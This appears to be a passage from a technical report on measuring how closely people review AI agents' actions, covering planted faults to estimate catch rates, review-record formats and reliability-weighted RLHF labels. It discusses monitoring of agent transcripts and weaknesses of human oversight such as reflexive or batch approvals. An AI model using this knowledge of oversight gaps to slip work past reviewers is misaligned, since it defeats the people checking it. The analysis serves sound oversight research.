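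The equivalent in AI oversight is to put known faults into the approval queue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends this alongside tracking dwell time, approvals per hour and how often people override the agent. The company has to make sure that an approved fault does no harm. Anthropic did this by changing only the text of the prompt. In code review, the system would have to keep a planted change from merging even after someone approves it.

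Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organization, want AI companies to report the results of such tests to governments. They point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Apollo has planted failures in records of real agent sessions to test the automated reviewers of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on the company staff who handle what the automated monitors flag.

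What a company measures depends on where it plants the faults. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. A fault planted at random in an agent's work would rarely reach a person, so it would mostly test the monitors. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted faults that get past both monitors and people. That is a sensible measure of overall danger, but to test the people separately, a company would have to plant faults among the transcripts they read.

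The result also depends on the kind of fault. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught security defects in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed them. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects that were visible in a few lines, such as a miscalculated buffer size, than those that required understanding more of the program, such as flaws in how it manages authentication. A company that plants only defects visible in a few lines will overestimate how well its reviewers catch defects in general.

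Planting errors may also improve the scrutiny it is meant to measure, because it makes faults more common and gives reviewers feedback. This is partly why airports do it. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate detection in ordinary work. Planted errors also can't be used to measure the false rejection rate, which requires checking how many of the ordinary items that reviewers rejected were sound.

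### How many planted errors are enough

A catch rate from a small number of planted errors is imprecise. The usual 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

where c is the measured catch rate and n is the number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 50 of 100 has a catch rate of 50%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Someone who reviews 200 items a day, 1% of them planted, sees two planted errors a day and needs 50 working days to reach 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or 200 working days, by which time both the agent and the reviewer's habits may have changed.

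Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one takes much less testing. With ten planted errors, a reviewer whose catch rate is 80% has a more than 99% chance of catching at least five, while one whose catch rate is 10% has a less than 0.2% chance. At the same rate of planting, ten errors take only five days.

A team of twenty such reviewers would see 40 planted errors a day and reach 100 in two and a half days, but the team's average could still hide large differences between reviewers.

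Anthropic's experiment is an extreme case because each tester saw only one planted command. Across all 1,053 commands, the catch rate was 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But the same rate could come from a group in which everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or from one in which a seventh of the testers catch every command and the rest catch none. A company would respond to these situations very differently, and it would need several planted errors per person to tell them apart.

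Precise estimates may not be feasible for staff who review only a few cases. If 1% of the 50 transcripts that people read each week at Anthropic were planted, collecting 100 results would take almost four years. Planting 10% would shorten that to 20 weeks, but reviewers would see a fake case about once every working day.

A company can instead have someone carefully re-review a random sample of approved items. This avoids having to invent realistic faults, but most of the sampled items will be sound. If a re-review of 299 randomly chosen approvals finds no faults, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approvals it sampled from are faulty, assuming the second reviewer misses nothing. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, and establishing that a model has reached that level takes 352 clean audits.

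### Why careful reviews can appear to do worse

People look harder at items that seem risky, so testing a scrutiny measure by checking whether closely reviewed items turn out to have fewer faults can give the wrong answer.

Suppose 10% of an agent's suspicious-looking changes are faulty, and reviewers examine these changes closely and catch 80% of the faults. Only 0.2% of its routine changes are faulty, and reviewers barely glance at these and catch 10% of the faults. Among the approved changes, 2.2% of the closely examined ones are faulty, compared with 0.18% of the routine ones. Close examination therefore appears to make a change 12 times as likely to be faulty, even though it caught most of the faults.

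Real projects sort their work this way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. They skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 41% of changes that reorganized code, but for only 25% of bug fixes. They skipped review for only 8–14% of people's changes, with little difference between types.

At Meta, an automated system called RADAR picks out low-risk changes and can approve many of them without a human reviewer. According to Adams and colleagues, changes reviewed by RADAR were later reversed at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR was designed to select safe changes, so these results don't show that it reviews better than a person, and Adams and colleagues say that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

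The same problem may explain some conflicting results in older research. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes one study in which files with security holes had more reviewers than other files, and another in which files later found to be defective had fewer reviewers and faster checks. Both results can be true if risky code attracts more attention and reviewers miss more faults when they pay less attention.

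In the Chromium OS data, reviews that took longer were more likely to have caught the security defect. But catching a defect can prolong a review, because the code's author has to submit a corrected version. Paul and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that reviewers with more experience were more likely to miss defects. Habituation could explain this, or the hardest changes may have been given to the most experienced reviewers.

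Random planting avoids the problem. If the company in the example hid 100 faults of similar difficulty in each group of changes, reviewers would catch about 80 among the suspicious changes and 10 among the routine ones. The planted faults mustn't make a routine change look suspicious, or reviewers will check it as carefully as a suspicious one. Re-reviewing a random sample of each group, including rejected changes, also works because it shows how many faults each group had to begin with.

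### What can be known about one approval

Nobody can measure a catch rate for one approval. The table lists what each measure can show about a single approval and about a series of approvals.

| Measure | One approval | A reviewer, queue or period |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the reviewer claims to have checked | How often such claims match the logs |
| Dwell time | Whether there was enough time to read the item | Changes in average time on similar items |
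| Traces | Which files the reviewer never opened | Which checks people skip when they are busy |
| Repeated items | Whether a second reviewer agrees | Consistency and a rough catch rate |
| Planted errors | Nothing, unless the item was itself planted | The catch rate, with a margin of error |

The log can sometimes show that an approval wasn't properly reviewed, but it can't prove that a proper review took place. A company can still make a useful estimate of the scrutiny behind each approval by planting errors and measuring how well its traces predict whether reviewers catch them, much as researchers compared inspection time with detection rates in colonoscopy.

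Suppose a company records whether reviewers opened the file behind each command. It plants 1,000 errors and compares them with 1,000 ordinary items that turned out to be sound.

| Outcome | Planted errors | Sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after opening the file | 150 | 400 |
| Approved without opening the file | 450 | 600 |
| Rejected | 400 | 0 |

Planted errors were 0.375 times as likely as sound items to be approved with the file opened (150 against 400), and 0.75 times as likely to be approved with the file unopened. If 2% of items are faulty before review, about 0.8% of approvals with an opened file are faulty, compared with 1.5% of those with an unopened file. The company could store either figure with the approval, as an estimate for approvals of that kind.

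This calculation also allows for reviewers who open a file because something looks wrong, since it counts how often they open the files behind sound items too. But it assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones. The team of twenty would need 25 working days to collect 1,000 planted results, and would have to do so again whenever a new agent or a redesigned prompt changed how people review.

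## Record formats that grade a review

Programmers and accountants have long kept review records that include more than a yes or no. Their formats are useful models for AI approvals, and people who use them have already found some ways a grade can mislead later readers.

### Review tags in the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers send each other proposed changes, called patches. People who look at a patch can attach a line with a tag and their name. In September 2007 the developers discussed using a Reviewed-by tag to document how much oversight a patch had received. A month later, in an email requesting comments, Jonathan Corbet (2007) pointed out that the tag had begun to appear without any discussion of what it meant, so it had added little value. Corbet drafted a "Reviewer's statement of oversight" to give it a fixed meaning.

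The project adopted the statement with small changes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, a person who offers a Reviewed-by tag now declares that they have carried out a technical review, are satisfied with the author's response to their comments, and believe the patch is worthwhile and free of known issues that would count against including it. They also declare that they don't guarantee it works. Corbet's draft also had reviewers accept that the project would keep a public record of their tag indefinitely, but the current statement omits this.

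| Tag | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed-by | A technical review under the four-point statement | How deep the review was, and whether the reviewer ran the code |
| Tested-by | The patch worked in some environment | Whether the tester read it |
| Acked-by | A maintainer accepts the patch, or the part that affects their own code | Whether they reviewed it in detail |
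| Cc | The person had a chance to comment and didn't | Whether they looked at it at all |

In the replies to Corbet, Jeremy Fitzhardinge ranked Tested-by above Acked-by, because someone who acknowledges a patch may have read only its summary. Randy Dunlap (2007) answered that a tester doesn't have to read the patch either, and that a patch could be "ugly as sin" and still work. Running code and reading it reveal different faults, so the tags don't form a single scale.

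Reviewed-by tags differ only in the name, and much of a tag's value depends on that name. According to the documentation, a patch is more likely to be accepted with tags from people known to understand the subject and review thoroughly. Relying on names works where maintainers know many of the reviewers, but not for preference labels from strangers. Under the same guidelines, authors should remove review tags from a patch that has changed substantially, since the reviewer never saw the new version.

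### Separate grades in crev

Crev is a system for sharing signed reviews of open-source packages, the ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. Its developer began work in 2018, hoping that programmers who each reviewed a few packages could together cover much of what they all use, as dpc explains in *LLM reviews in cargo-crev*. Each review identifies the package by its digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents, so changing the contents changes the digest. The reviewer grades thoroughness, understanding and the package itself separately.

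MaulingMonkey (2019), in *crev-proofs*, reproduces the project's official time guides for thoroughness. The last two columns below apply Lijo's checking-time formula to these guides, for faults that take an average of five or twenty minutes to find.

| Thoroughness | Time per file | Catch rate, 5-minute faults | Catch rate, 20-minute faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seconds | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
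| Low | About 2 minutes | 33% | 10% |
| Medium | About 15 minutes | 95% | 53% |
| High | An hour or more | Almost 100% | 95% or more |

The same grade can therefore stand for very different catch rates, even before allowing for the length of the file.

Understanding has its own scale, from none to complete. A reviewer who spends an hour on a file in an unfamiliar programming language can report high thoroughness and little understanding. As in the drift-diffusion example, a hasty reviewer who understands the code can be right more often than a cautious one who doesn't, so a grade for effort alone could rank the less accurate reviewer higher.

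All of these grades are the reviewers' own claims. In a sample review on the project's page, dpc claims high thoroughness and high understanding, then adds in the comment field that they wrote the package and that it is trivial. Without the comment, a reader could take this for an independent audit. Reviewers also apply the scale differently. Under the official criteria, a "positive" package is secure and fine to use, possibly with minor issues, but MaulingMonkey generally also expects good documentation and tests.

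Default values cause another problem. In Crev's source code, the preset for a positive review is low thoroughness and medium understanding, and the form that sunsided (2023) posted in *cargo crev review* contains those values. A reviewer who saves the form unchanged has declared about two minutes per file, a good understanding and a positive rating. These claims are modest, but they look the same as those of a reviewer who chose each value deliberately. Starting from the code's empty preset, with no thoroughness, no understanding and a neutral rating, would be safer because reviewers would have to change a value to claim anything.

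Crev now also accepts reviews done with a language model. An extra block in the record names the model and its version, if known, and marks whether a human guided it in an interactive session. This mark defaults to no, so leaving it out doesn't overstate the human's role. But it is again a single bit, and a person who typed one instruction and a person who went through every file with the model can both say that they guided it.

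The time guides also don't apply to models, because a model may read a whole file in seconds, which counts as skimming or no review on the official scale. Its written report is better evidence of what it examined. According to the crev instructions reposted on SkillsMP, the full report goes into the comment field by default.

### A deep review of a small change

A user of cargo-crev, the edition of crev for the Rust programming language, reported a fault in how the software combines grades. Suppose one reviewer examines version 1.0 of a package with medium thoroughness and understanding. Version 1.0.1 only fixes documentation typos and the formatting of some numbers. A second reviewer reads those changes and truthfully grades both thoroughness and understanding as high. If a programmer sets cargo-crev to accept only packages reviewed with high understanding, version 1.0.1 passes, although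 nobody has claimed to understand most of its code that well.

A reply to the report confirmed the fault. It proposed tracing the updates back to the last full review and using the lowest grade along the way, which cargo-crev didn't yet do.

The lowest grade can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a package has 10,000 lines with one fault per 1,000 lines, and an update adds ten lines with the same fault rate.

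| Reviews | Catch rate, package | Catch rate, update | Catch rate, combined | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate review, then a close look at the update | 50% | 95% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Close review, then a glance at the update | 95% | 10% | 94.9% | 10% |

In the second row, the lowest figure is far too pessimistic for accidental faults. It may be about right for deliberate ones, because an attacker who knows that reviewers only glance at updates will hide malicious code in one, and ten lines can be enough. The record should therefore keep each grade with the exact code it covers, so that readers can combine the grades according to the kind of fault that worries them.

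Reviews of AI-written code can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a reviewer skims an agent's 3,000-line pull request, asks for one correction, reads the twelve corrected lines carefully and approves. If the log records the whole pull request as carefully read, the other 2,988 lines look better reviewed than they were.

Distrust's *SigRev Spec*, a draft format for signed reviews, requires reviewers to list the files they covered and state whether they were reviewing function, security, readability or reproducibility (whether others can rebuild the same program from the code). They also have to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. This rating is less useful than the stated scope, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often felt very confident after missing a defect. The format would accept even the draft's joke sample of a security review, which covers every file with high confidence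 and whose only comment is "Very Secure, much wow".

### Assurance levels in auditing

Accountants word their conclusions to show how much checking they did. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checking information other than past financial accounts, sets out two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company has prepared its emissions figures properly. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material error.

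Unlike Crev's thoroughness scale, which grades effort, these levels grade the risk that remains after the review. In the notation used for approvals, that risk is roughly p(1 − c), the chance that the information is wrong and the accountant misses the error. To bring it down to 1%, an accountant needs a catch rate of 50% if 2% of such reports are wrong, but 90% if 10% are. Readers most want to know the remaining risk, but accountants reach these levels by professional judgment, without measuring a catch rate.

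IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers companies' sustainability reports, explains that limited assurance ranges from just enough added confidence to matter to barely short of reasonable assurance. Limited assurance has no fixed minimum of procedures, so two reports with the same wording can rest on very different amounts of work. An accountant may also give different levels of assurance for different parts of one report if readers can tell which part received which level, a separation that cargo-crev's check lacked.

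The terms of the engagement set the level of assurance before the work begins, so the accountant can't simply choose a higher one at the end. An accountant who finds signs of a material error during limited-assurance work may have to investigate further before reaching a conclusion.

A permission prompt could let reviewers approve with either "I checked this command and the files it uses" or "I saw no obvious problem". Some people would still pick the stronger statement without checking, but a reviewer who had only glanced at the command could approve it without overstating what they did.

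### Software supply-chain attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a piece of software, such as which machine built it and from what code. Programs can check attestations before a company installs the software. The in-toto project defines a common format for them, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of trust that rely on them.

In a guest post for SLSA (2023), in-toto's maintainers gave examples of attestations for one imaginary program. The attestation for human review contains the result "PASSED", a link to the review and a time. In practice the reviewer would also sign it. The attestation for automated tests lists the tests that passed, and another names the compiler (the tool that turned the code into a program) and one of its security settings. These examples include more detail about how the compiler ran than about how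 the reviewer worked.

SLSA's *Source* requirements set rules for the review itself. At the highest level, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, and one of them may be the author. The system must show reviewers clearly what the change would do, and somebody must review any later edits before the code is merged. SLSA also recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. But two people who approve everything without reading it would still meet the two-person rule. SLSA lets each code-hosting system design its own detailed records.

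The software library *predicate* (autogov, 2026) produces attestations. It uses its own format for source reviews because its developers found no in-toto or SLSA standard for them. The format stores the number of approvals and the number of distinct approvers. For each approver, it can also record the time of approval, the version approved, whether that version is out of date and whether the approver is a bot. It has no field for the depth of the review.

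Autogov handles missing evidence well. If it can't read the full list of accounts that are allowed to bypass the review rules, it marks the list as incomplete, so an empty list means "unknown" rather than "nobody". A scrutiny record likewise needs to distinguish a missing dwell time from a dwell time of zero.

A company could add a claim about review depth to SLSA's summaries, which allow custom properties whose names begin with "ORG_SOURCE_". But a summary describes a whole version of the software, including all earlier changes, so a single depth grade could repeat crev's mistake. SLSA partly solves this problem for its own controls by requiring the company to identify the version from which a control has applied without a gap. The company makes no claim about anything older. A claim about review depth would also need a starting point.

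### Edits and batches in AI review

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for recording work that people share with AI agents. If a reviewer changes an agent's draft before approving it, CHAP stores an "override" with the draft's digest, the exact changes, the final version, the reviewer's name and the reason. In their example, a customer's order arrived broken, and the reviewer makes the agent's reply warmer and adds a goodwill credit. An optional mark shows whether the reviewer only improved how the agent expressed its decision or replaced the decision.

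An edit is good evidence that the reviewer read the part they changed, but weak evidence that they read the rest. Someone who rewrites the greeting in a refund message may never have checked the refund amount. An approval without edits provides even less evidence of review. Shahid and colleagues caution against treating overrides as ground truth, because reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

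CHAP can also record the depth of review that the company's rules required. Under one sample rule, a high-stakes task always gets a full review, and so does any answer with model-reported confidence below 0.70. Confidence between 0.70 and 0.85 leads to a spot check. These entries record the assigned review, which may differ from what the reviewer did. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP offers no defence against "a human who approves without reading the artefact". Its digital signatures can show who approved something and help expose later tampering, but a careless approval gets a valid signature too.

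*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) gives an unusually open account of how its human ratings were made. The paper sorts AI agents' tools into five classes by how far people can reverse their effects. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry of 536 tools with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, rating 148 and leaving two unrated for lack of evidence.

| How Sufi gave the rating | Ratings |
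|---|---|
| Interactively, with an explanation | 9 |
| By approving AI proposals in batches | 139 |

Of the 148 ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry. Because 94% of the ratings began as AI proposals, this figure mostly compares one set of AI-assisted labels with another. Without that disclosure, a reader would probably conclude that a human expert disagreed with the registry about half the time. Waghmare and Sufi therefore report no agreement statistic and don't present the review as independent validation. They also acknowledge that some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. One overlooked an option that lets a browser tool write to a file. They kept the approved ratings as collected instead of quietly correcting them.

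People who reuse only the ratings may not see the disclosure, which is in the paper's text. A "single or batch" field on each rating would let them separate the nine interactive ratings from the other 139.

### A record for one approval

The table below combines these ideas in a record for one approval, again of the command "python3 setup.py". In one case a user decides on the spot, and in the other a saved rule allows the command. The values are invented, and the record would also include the usual name, time and decision.

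| Field | Live decision | Saved rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item digest | Command 3fa9…, setup.py 81c2… | Command 3fa9…, setup.py 81c2… | Required |
| What the screen displayed | The command and a one-line description, then setup.py | Nothing | Required |
| Single or batch | Single | Not applicable | Required |
| Live decision or standing rule | Live | Rule 12, with a link to the approval that created it | Required |
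| Dwell time | 48 seconds | Not applicable | Optional |
| Checks run | Opened setup.py, ran no tests | Not applicable | Optional |
| Declared depth | "Read setup.py but not the packages it installs" | Not applicable | Optional |
| Position in session | Prompt 37, 52 minutes after a break | Not applicable | Optional |
| Reviewer's recent catch rate | 14 of 20 planted errors in the past month | Not applicable | Optional |

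The approval software can fill in the four required fields without asking the reviewer anything. The digest has to cover setup.py as well as the command, because someone could later change the file without changing the command. The record of what the screen displayed helps distinguish carelessness from missing information, which accounted for part of the low catch rates in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The link to the original approval lets an auditor check what the user had examined before creating the rule.

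When a reviewer approves items in a batch, the log should store the number of items and one dwell time for the whole batch. If the reviewer approves 50 items in a minute and the software copies that minute into every record, each record will show 60 seconds, although the average was 1.2 seconds per item.

The other fields are optional because they aren't always available or reliable, though legal record-keeping rules may require some of them. The declaration should start blank. If the form requires an answer, many reviewers will probably accept the suggested one, and nobody will be able to tell which answers reviewers thought about. Recording the position in the session is mainly a convenience, since you can usually work it out from the timestamps. In every optional field, a blank should mean "unknown".

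A company can measure the catch rate only if it plants errors. Storing the rate as a count, such as 14 of 20, rather than as a percentage preserves the sample size needed to calculate its uncertainty. Here the catch rate is 70%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. If 2% of similar commands are faulty before review and the reviewer rejects no sound ones, about 0.6% of the approved commands are faulty, but the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.0%. Counts from different months are also easy to add together, as long as the planted errors were of the same kind.

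### Why one score loses information

A single scrutiny score would depend on choices its readers can't see, though it would be simpler than recording all of this separately. Suppose reviewer A catches 90% of ordinary bugs and 10% of password leaks, while reviewer B catches 50% of each. The table shows their overall catch rates on three mixes of planted errors.

| Planted errors | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
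|---|---|---|
| 80% bugs, 20% leaks | 74% | 50% |
| 50% bugs, 50% leaks | 50% | 50% |
| 20% bugs, 80% leaks | 26% | 50% |

Either reviewer can score higher, depending on which errors the company planted. A team worried about leaks should prefer B's approvals in all three cases, but it would need separate catch rates for each kind of error to know that.

A low score also doesn't show what to fix. One approval might score badly because the reviewer clicked within a second, and another because the prompt never displayed the script that the command would run. Slowing the reviewer down might help in the first case, but the second needs a prompt that displays the script.

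A company that keeps the separate fields, not only the scores, can recalculate its estimates if it later finds that dwell time predicts caught errors poorly on its own items. Anyone who needs a single number, for instance to choose which approvals to re-examine first, can calculate one and store it next to the original fields, along with the date and the formula.

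## Using the scrutiny record in training and at gates

Recording scrutiny is worthwhile only if someone then treats weak approvals differently from strong ones. A developer can give weak approvals less influence in training, and software at a gate can require stronger approval for more dangerous actions.

### A model of mixed labels

A log of approvals mixes real judgments with reflexive clicks. For each decision, let s stand for the recorded signs of scrutiny, such as whether the reviewer opened the file, and let a(s) be the probability that a reviewer who left those signs actually judged the item. A reviewer who didn't judge it gave a default answer, which is "approve" with probability d. If q(x) is the probability that a reviewer who does judge item x approves it, then

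P(approve) = a(s)·q(x) + (1 − a(s))·d

The developer wants to learn q(x). Ordinary training treats every click as a judgment, as if a(s) were always 1. Instead, the developer can have the model predict q(x), put that prediction through the formula, and compare the result with the recorded decision. When a(s) is small, the result stays close to d whatever q(x) is, so the decision hardly changes what the model learns.

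Suppose reviewers approve 95% of sound items and 20% of faulty ones when they judge them, and approve everything when they don't (d = 1). The table shows how strong each decision is as evidence under these assumptions.

| Chance that the reviewer judged the item | An approval is more likely for a sound item by a factor of | A rejection is more likely for a faulty item by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
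| 100% | 4.75 | 16 |
| 50% | 1.63 | 16 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 16 |

Rejections keep their full weight because, with d = 1, only a reviewer who judged the item could have rejected it. This weight drops quickly if reflexive reviewers sometimes reject at random. With d = 0.97 and a 10% chance of a real judgment, the last figure in the table falls from 16 to 3.3.

A company can estimate a(s) from planted errors. Reflexive answers don't depend on the item, so they add equally to the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and the gap between the two is proportional to a(s). If attentive reviewers catch 80% of faults and reject 5% of sound items, their gap is 75 percentage points. A group of decisions with a catch rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 3% has a gap of 7 points, so about 9% of those decisions were real judgments. This assumes that the signs of scrutiny don't depend on the item. If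 reviewers open files mainly when something looks wrong, the company has to estimate separately how often they open them for faulty items and for sound ones.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a similar model for paid online workers, some of whom pick bad labels to earn more per hour. It estimates which workers are reliable and which labels are probably correct, without being given any correct answers. But a worker who is reliable overall can still give some bad labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that several reward models give each annotator a single reliability number that stays the same in every context. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort their labels. A fixed number for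 each person would miss such changes, whereas a(s) can differ between two decisions the same person makes in one afternoon.

### Two approvals against one rejection

Sometimes several people review the same item and disagree. Suppose 10% of items are faulty. Two reflexive reviewers, who each catch 10% of faults and reject 3% of sound items, approve an item. A careful reviewer, who catches 80% of faults and rejects 5% of sound items, rejects it. A majority vote would approve the item.

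The table works out how often each kind of item would produce these three votes.

| | Faulty item | Sound item |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 10% | 90% |
| Both reflexive reviewers approve | 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.97 × 0.97 |
| The careful reviewer rejects | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Product | 6.5% | 4.2% |

The chance that the item is faulty is 6.5 / (6.5 + 4.2), or about 60%. The careful rejection multiplies the odds of a fault by 16, and each reflexive approval lowers them by only 7%. It would take eight reflexive approvals to bring the chance of a fault below half.

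The calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent once we know whether the item is faulty. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the standard model and a simplification of reality. The assumption matters little here because reflexive approvals are such weak evidence, but it matters a great deal when two careful reviewers both approve. If their errors are independent, the chance of a fault drops from 10% to 0.5%. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it drops only to 2.3%. Reviewers who see the same uninformative prompt are likely to miss the same faults.

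One extension of the model, GLAD, allows for hard items that mislead everybody. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's chance of a correct label as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the person's ability and β is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the answers

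The weighted vote requires each reviewer's error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was patient records, which contain many measurement errors.

The method can start from a guess at the answers, such as the majority's choice for each item. It estimates how often each person errs if that guess is right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For a yes-or-no decision, each person has two rates, a catch rate and a false rejection rate. The mixed-label model adds a reason for these rates to vary from one decision to the next.

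Dawid and Skene's method works only if several people review the same items. Several people often label the same item, but usually only one person answers a permission prompt, so a company would need to plant errors to learn that person's error rates.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers with preference labels from 227 annotators. They first estimated each annotator's reliability and inferred the better answer in each pair. They then dropped the pairs that came out as ties, which made up 29% of the dataset, compared with 12% under plain voting. In training, they gave the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agreed.

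The table shows results for one small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The score is its win rate against an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions.

| Preference labels used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 43.7% |
| Plain vote, with weights for agreement | 42.5% |
| Plain vote, without the pairs annotators were least confident about | 45.2% |
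| Estimated reliability, equal weights | 45.4% |
| Estimated reliability, with weights for agreement | 46.6% |

Declared confidence, a much simpler signal, achieved about half of the full method's gain. Weights without the reliability estimates seem to have made results slightly worse. The gain also depended on the model. With Qwen2.5 and the same training method, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

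These weights measure agreement, which can be low even when scrutiny is high. If two careful annotators disagree about a close call, the pair they labeled counts for less. Huang and colleagues reduce this effect by giving an evenly split pair about 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

### Fast answers as strong preferences

Response time is one of the easiest signs of scrutiny to record. Another group of methods uses it instead to estimate how strongly somebody preferred an answer, which a label doesn't show. In the drift-diffusion model, people decide faster when one option is much better, so a faster choice suggests a stronger preference.

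Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from a simple consequence of the model. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and set the threshold for deciding to 1, then

reward gap = average choice / average time

Suppose A beats B by 3 points on one question and by 6 on another. Labelers choose A 99.75% of the time on the first and 99.999% on the second, so their choices are almost identical, but their average response times are 0.33 and 0.17 units. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for simple linear rewards, the error in estimating rewards from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that using response times makes it grow far more slowly.

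Their method also did better in experiments, including one on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images. However, they simulated both the choices and the times with the model their method assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people behave like the model, but it is doubtful whether they do.

Echenique and colleagues address disagreement among labelers. If 60% of people prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 3, the average preference favors B. Yet in the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1, about 53% of choices go to A. The researchers can't recover the average preference from choices alone, but they can if they also have response times, even when each labeler is anonymous and makes only one choice.

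They tested this on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum today and $10 later. The estimate's direction was about 6.5 degrees from the target with choices alone and about 3.6 degrees when response times were added. This is encouraging, but comparing two amounts of money is much quicker than reading two long answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) also found that response times helped a model adapt to a new person's preferences when choices alone were not enough.

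Reflexive labelers are a particular problem for the method of Echenique and colleagues, which assumes that everyone has the same threshold. They prove that if thresholds differ, the estimate approaches the threshold of the least cautious labeler as the data grow. A few people who click almost at random could therefore distort the estimate for everyone. They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each observable group, such as each type of task. A scrutiny record could help define those groups.

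The most relevant test is in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which used real response times from people comparing AI answers. It ranked each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest and trained a reward model to give the faster ones larger margins. People are compared only with themselves so that fast readers aren't mistaken for people with strong opinions. With simulated times, the method matched ordinary training using 61–83% of the data.

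It then failed on the real times in MultiPref. The table compares three signals by their effect on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

| Signal of a strong preference | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Response time | No benefit |
| The annotator's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | +0.6 points, possibly chance |
| Agreement among the four annotators of each pair | +3.0 points |

The reward model that used agreement as its signal matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. A developer with one label per pair would have to buy several more labels for each pair to use this signal.

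Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times failed because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, fill in categories and write justifications, all of which took time. If so, a developer should stop timing when the annotator makes the choice, before the form asks for anything else. Response time may still be useful in a simpler task.

ResponseRank treats a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference, but a fast answer may also be careless. If many of the answers were reflexive clicks, ResponseRank would give the most weight to people who had read the least. A scrutiny record could be used to give those answers less weight.

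Questions with known answers can help separate strong preferences from careless clicks. Suppose each question has two options and an attentive labeler always answers correctly. If 95% of a labeler's fast answers are correct, about 90% were real judgments, and the labeler was probably fast because the questions were clear. If only 55% are correct, about 10% were real judgments, and the developer should discount that labeler's other fast answers too. These questions are usually easy, though, so they provide little evidence about fast answers to hard ones.

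### When weighting does harm

Some developers would rather collect more labels than document them better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who in 2022 banned a few workers for very poor work but otherwise didn't filter by label quality. They hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return comparable to that of a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

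A simple calculation shows when that is a good bet. On a close call, labelers who pay attention with probability a shift the observed result only a times as far from an even split as fully attentive ones. If the developer gives each label a weight w, the labels are worth about

(Σwa)² / Σw²

fully attentive labels. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels, half with a 90% chance of a real judgment and half with a 10% chance.

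| Weighting | Worth in fully attentive labels |
|---|---|
| All labels equal | 2,500 |
| Weights equal to the true chances | 4,100 |
| Careless half deleted | 4,050 |
| The same weights assigned at random | about 1,520 |
| Weights reversed | about 200 |

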